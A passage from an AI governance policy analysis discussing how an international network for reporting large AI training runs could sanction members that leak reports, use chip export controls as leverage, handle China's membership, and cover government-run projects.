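Suppose Malaysia's regulator leaks a Japanese request about the divided training run described earlier, and the other nine members suspend the regulator. Japan would lose the notice about the 40,000 chips in Malaysia and see only 8 × 10<sup>25</sup> of the run's 1.2 × 10<sup>26</sup> FLOP, which is below a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup>. The suspension would protect Japan's future requests, but it would also make Malaysia a good place to hide part of a run.

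If suspended, Malaysia would lose notices about Malaysian companies training AI models abroad, though there may be few such notices. It would also lose foreign help when a local customer refused to name its owner. The commercial damage could be worse, since developers may avoid a country whose regulator leaks their plans. But a developer that wanted less scrutiny might find the country more attractive.

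A country that hosts little compute can also matter more than its share suggests. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25, but Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, according to Juniewicz's *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*. A network would need Malaysia's cooperation to trace such chips.

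Japan could replace some of what it lost by asking the developer directly. If an American cloud company owned the Malaysian site, the US government might also obtain the records from the parent company. Liu and Turobov (2026), in *AI supply chain country report*, warn that a government does not gain control just by hosting an activity or being home to its owner. In this case, though, Malaysia and the United States would have separate ways to obtain the same records.

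The other members could therefore suspend Malaysia without serious harm to themselves. Whether Malaysia then improved would probably depend more on its customers and its supply of chips than on the reports it stopped receiving.

### Suspending the United States

Suppose the United States has passed a reporting law and joined the network, with the Department of Commerce as its regulator. Suppose Commerce then uses a Norwegian report to help an American cloud company win a customer from a Norwegian competitor.

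If the other members suspended the United States, they would lose notices covering most of the world's compute. Norway would no longer hear when a Norwegian-owned company trained a model in Virginia. It would also get no answers about the American models Norwegians use, unless the developers chose to provide them.

The US government would lose foreign notices about American companies, but it could replace many of them by ordering those companies to report their foreign sites. Notices about other countries' companies would be harder to replace. US rules generally still allow Chinese customers to rent compute abroad, according to Epoch AI, so the Malaysian regulator might know about a Chinese training run of great interest to American officials. The ability to withhold such information would give the other members their strongest leverage.

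Members would also have to consider US retaliation. The US Commerce Department administers the export controls on advanced chips, and a country that voted for suspension might fear delays to its next chip order. Under a consensus rule like Egmont's, a single objector couldn't block the decision, but the rule wouldn't help if no member dared to propose suspension.

For now, the other countries have very little to lose, because the United States has no federal reporting duty. The problem would arise only once the United States joined the network.

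### Penalties short of suspension

Norway could respond without anyone's consent by sending Commerce the short notice but not the full report. The members together could also take away American committee seats or stop holding meetings in the United States.

The Egmont Group imposed similar partial penalties on Russia ten months before suspending it, so members can agree on such measures, but Russia didn't change course. Partial penalties also invite retaliation. If Norway sent Commerce fewer details and Commerce responded in kind, Norway would probably suffer more. Partial penalties are therefore better at protecting information than at changing a large member's behaviour.

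### Reports that continue during suspension

A suspended Egmont member must keep paying its dues. A compute network could similarly require a suspended member to keep sending notices. Each government would have to accept this requirement when it joined, and probably put it into national law. An angry government could still stop sending notices, and the network would have no obvious way to force it to continue.

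Placing the duty on companies, as the EU does, would be safer. If other countries suspended the United States, American developers that sell large models in Europe would still have to send the Commission their compute estimates. This requirement is already EU law and does not depend on American consent.

But such a report can be little more than a single figure, and it doesn't cover a model that the developer keeps out of Europe. Other large markets could copy the rule and ask for more, including the location of the chips. A small country would have less success, because a developer might stop selling there, so it would depend on the Commission to share what it knew.

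### A network of allies

Governments could also try to avoid the problem by admitting only countries they trust. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) proposes a coalition of democracies to build AI infrastructure. Its members might agree on confidentiality rules more easily than a worldwide network would.

Existing alliances support this idea. Belfield points out that the United States already shares sensitive intelligence with its Five Eyes partners (Australia, Britain, Canada and New Zealand) and military intelligence with NATO allies. These countries have staff with security clearances and long experience of protecting each other's secrets. They also have many other reasons to stay on good terms, which may deter leaks better than a formal penalty.

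But an alliance without China would make the imbalance larger. Leaving out China's 10% of compute raises the American share from 72% to 80%. The United States would have to agree to join, and its allies would be relying on its goodwill because they would have even less prospect of suspending it.

### Access to chips

Chips are a separate source of pressure because a government can physically withhold them. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) contrasts chips with data, algorithms and trained models, which are much harder to keep from people.

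Belfield proposes a Secure Chips Agreement on this basis. Only countries that met international safety requirements could import large quantities of the best AI chips. A noncompliant country could keep using its existing chips but would fall behind as newer ones appeared. If it later complied, the exporters could let it buy again. Belfield argues that only the United States, Taiwan, the Netherlands, Japan and South Korea would have to take part, since companies there dominate the supply chain. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026).

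This would give the network strong leverage over Malaysia. CNAS (2026), an American think tank, finds that demand for AI chips is growing faster than factories can expand, and that the resulting shortage has increased American leverage. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, the main Chinese alternative, will produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026.

The five suppliers would still have to act together. *Taiwan reportedly weighs tougher AI chip export curbs* (Chen, 2026) reports that in June 2026 Taiwan was considering tougher limits on AI chip exports to China, which would bring its rules closer to American ones. Even close partners evidently had different rules at the time.

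Importing countries may also resist. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* criticises the assumption that governments will readily give up sovereignty for American technology. CSIS's *Tokenpolitik* says Huawei sells governments complete packages of data centres, software, training and maintenance, which can make up for weaker chips. Huawei's low chip output limits how many countries could switch to it, but a small host might not need many chips.

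Smuggling weakens the pressure but doesn't remove it. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers had brought the equivalent of 660,000 H100s into China by the end of 2025 (median estimate, with a range of 290,000 to 1.6 million). A large, determined country can therefore partly get around the controls, at some expense.

None of this would discipline the United States, because Taiwan and the Netherlands would have to cut off their most important ally and customer, which is very hard to imagine. Control over chips is a good way to deal with a small host, but it makes the largest member more powerful.

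### Should China be a member?

According to Belfield, the main argument for including China in an international AI agency is that countries would be less likely to undercut each other's safety rules if all the main developers belonged to it. A reporting network would have a further reason to include China, because without it members would receive no official notices about most training runs there, and few other countries train frontier models.

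Belfield also gives three reasons why membership may fail: general hostility between China and the United States, Chinese objections to the chip controls, and fear of Chinese espionage. Belfield therefore thinks an agency made up of American allies is more likely. The fear of espionage applies especially to a network whose reports describe where models are and how companies protect them.

Threatening to withhold chips wouldn't add much pressure on China, because the United States already restricts them, but offering more chips might. Belfield's agreement would let China earn looser controls by accepting checks, but this would face strong opposition in the United States. Anthropic, which competes with Chinese developers, wants tighter limits on their access to compute. China can also apply pressure. It has about 90% of the rare earths needed to make semiconductors, according to *New report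 shows US chip industry’s reliance on China* (Ruberry, 2026).

A network without China could still learn something about Chinese AI training. Members could collect notices about Chinese companies that rented chips on their territory. Most of China's leading developers also publish details of their models, according to *Two Loops* (2026) by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress. But they normally publish after training, so this can't replace advance notice.

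The most realistic option may be a separate and much smaller exchange with China. The two sides could begin by sharing the approximate size and dates of very large training runs, leaving out customers, sites and security measures. Neither would have to reveal much or trust the other with a full report.

### When the government is behind the training run

All these arrangements depend on a regulator being willing to report what it knows. It may not be if its own government owns the data centre, pays for the training or directs the project. An FIU can face a similar conflict when a bank reports a minister. But a secret military model might be a national project, which a minister's money usually isn't, and officials could sincerely believe that reporting it would harm their country.

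Private companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's category for Chinese chip owners covers companies based in China and does not imply state ownership. Belfield thinks the United States is unlikely to nationalise its AI companies, because of the cost and the legal obstacles. A more immediate difficulty is that a private developer working under a government contract or on a classified project might be forbidden to file an ordinary notice.

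The Manhattan Project is an extreme example of how much a government can hide. Belfield recounts how it kept much of its funding secret from the Vice President, the Cabinet and Congress. Even a fully independent regulator at the time would have had nothing to report.

Belfield argues that a joint project between several governments would be harder to hide. The partners would have to tell each other when a training run would start, how long it would last, and how much compute and which data it would use. They could then reassure rival governments by sharing some of this information, along with edited safety results. But the United States would have to accept partners in its most sensitive work, and Belfield expects it to keep the final say.

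Members could agree on a minimal notice for national projects, giving only the total compute and the dates. A government could withhold everything else on security grounds. Outsiders could do some checking, because large sites are hard to conceal. Epoch AI has estimated that Huawei's data centre in Horinger, Inner Mongolia, has 7% of the capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Such estimates can show that a government has enough chips for a large run, but not whether it has started one.
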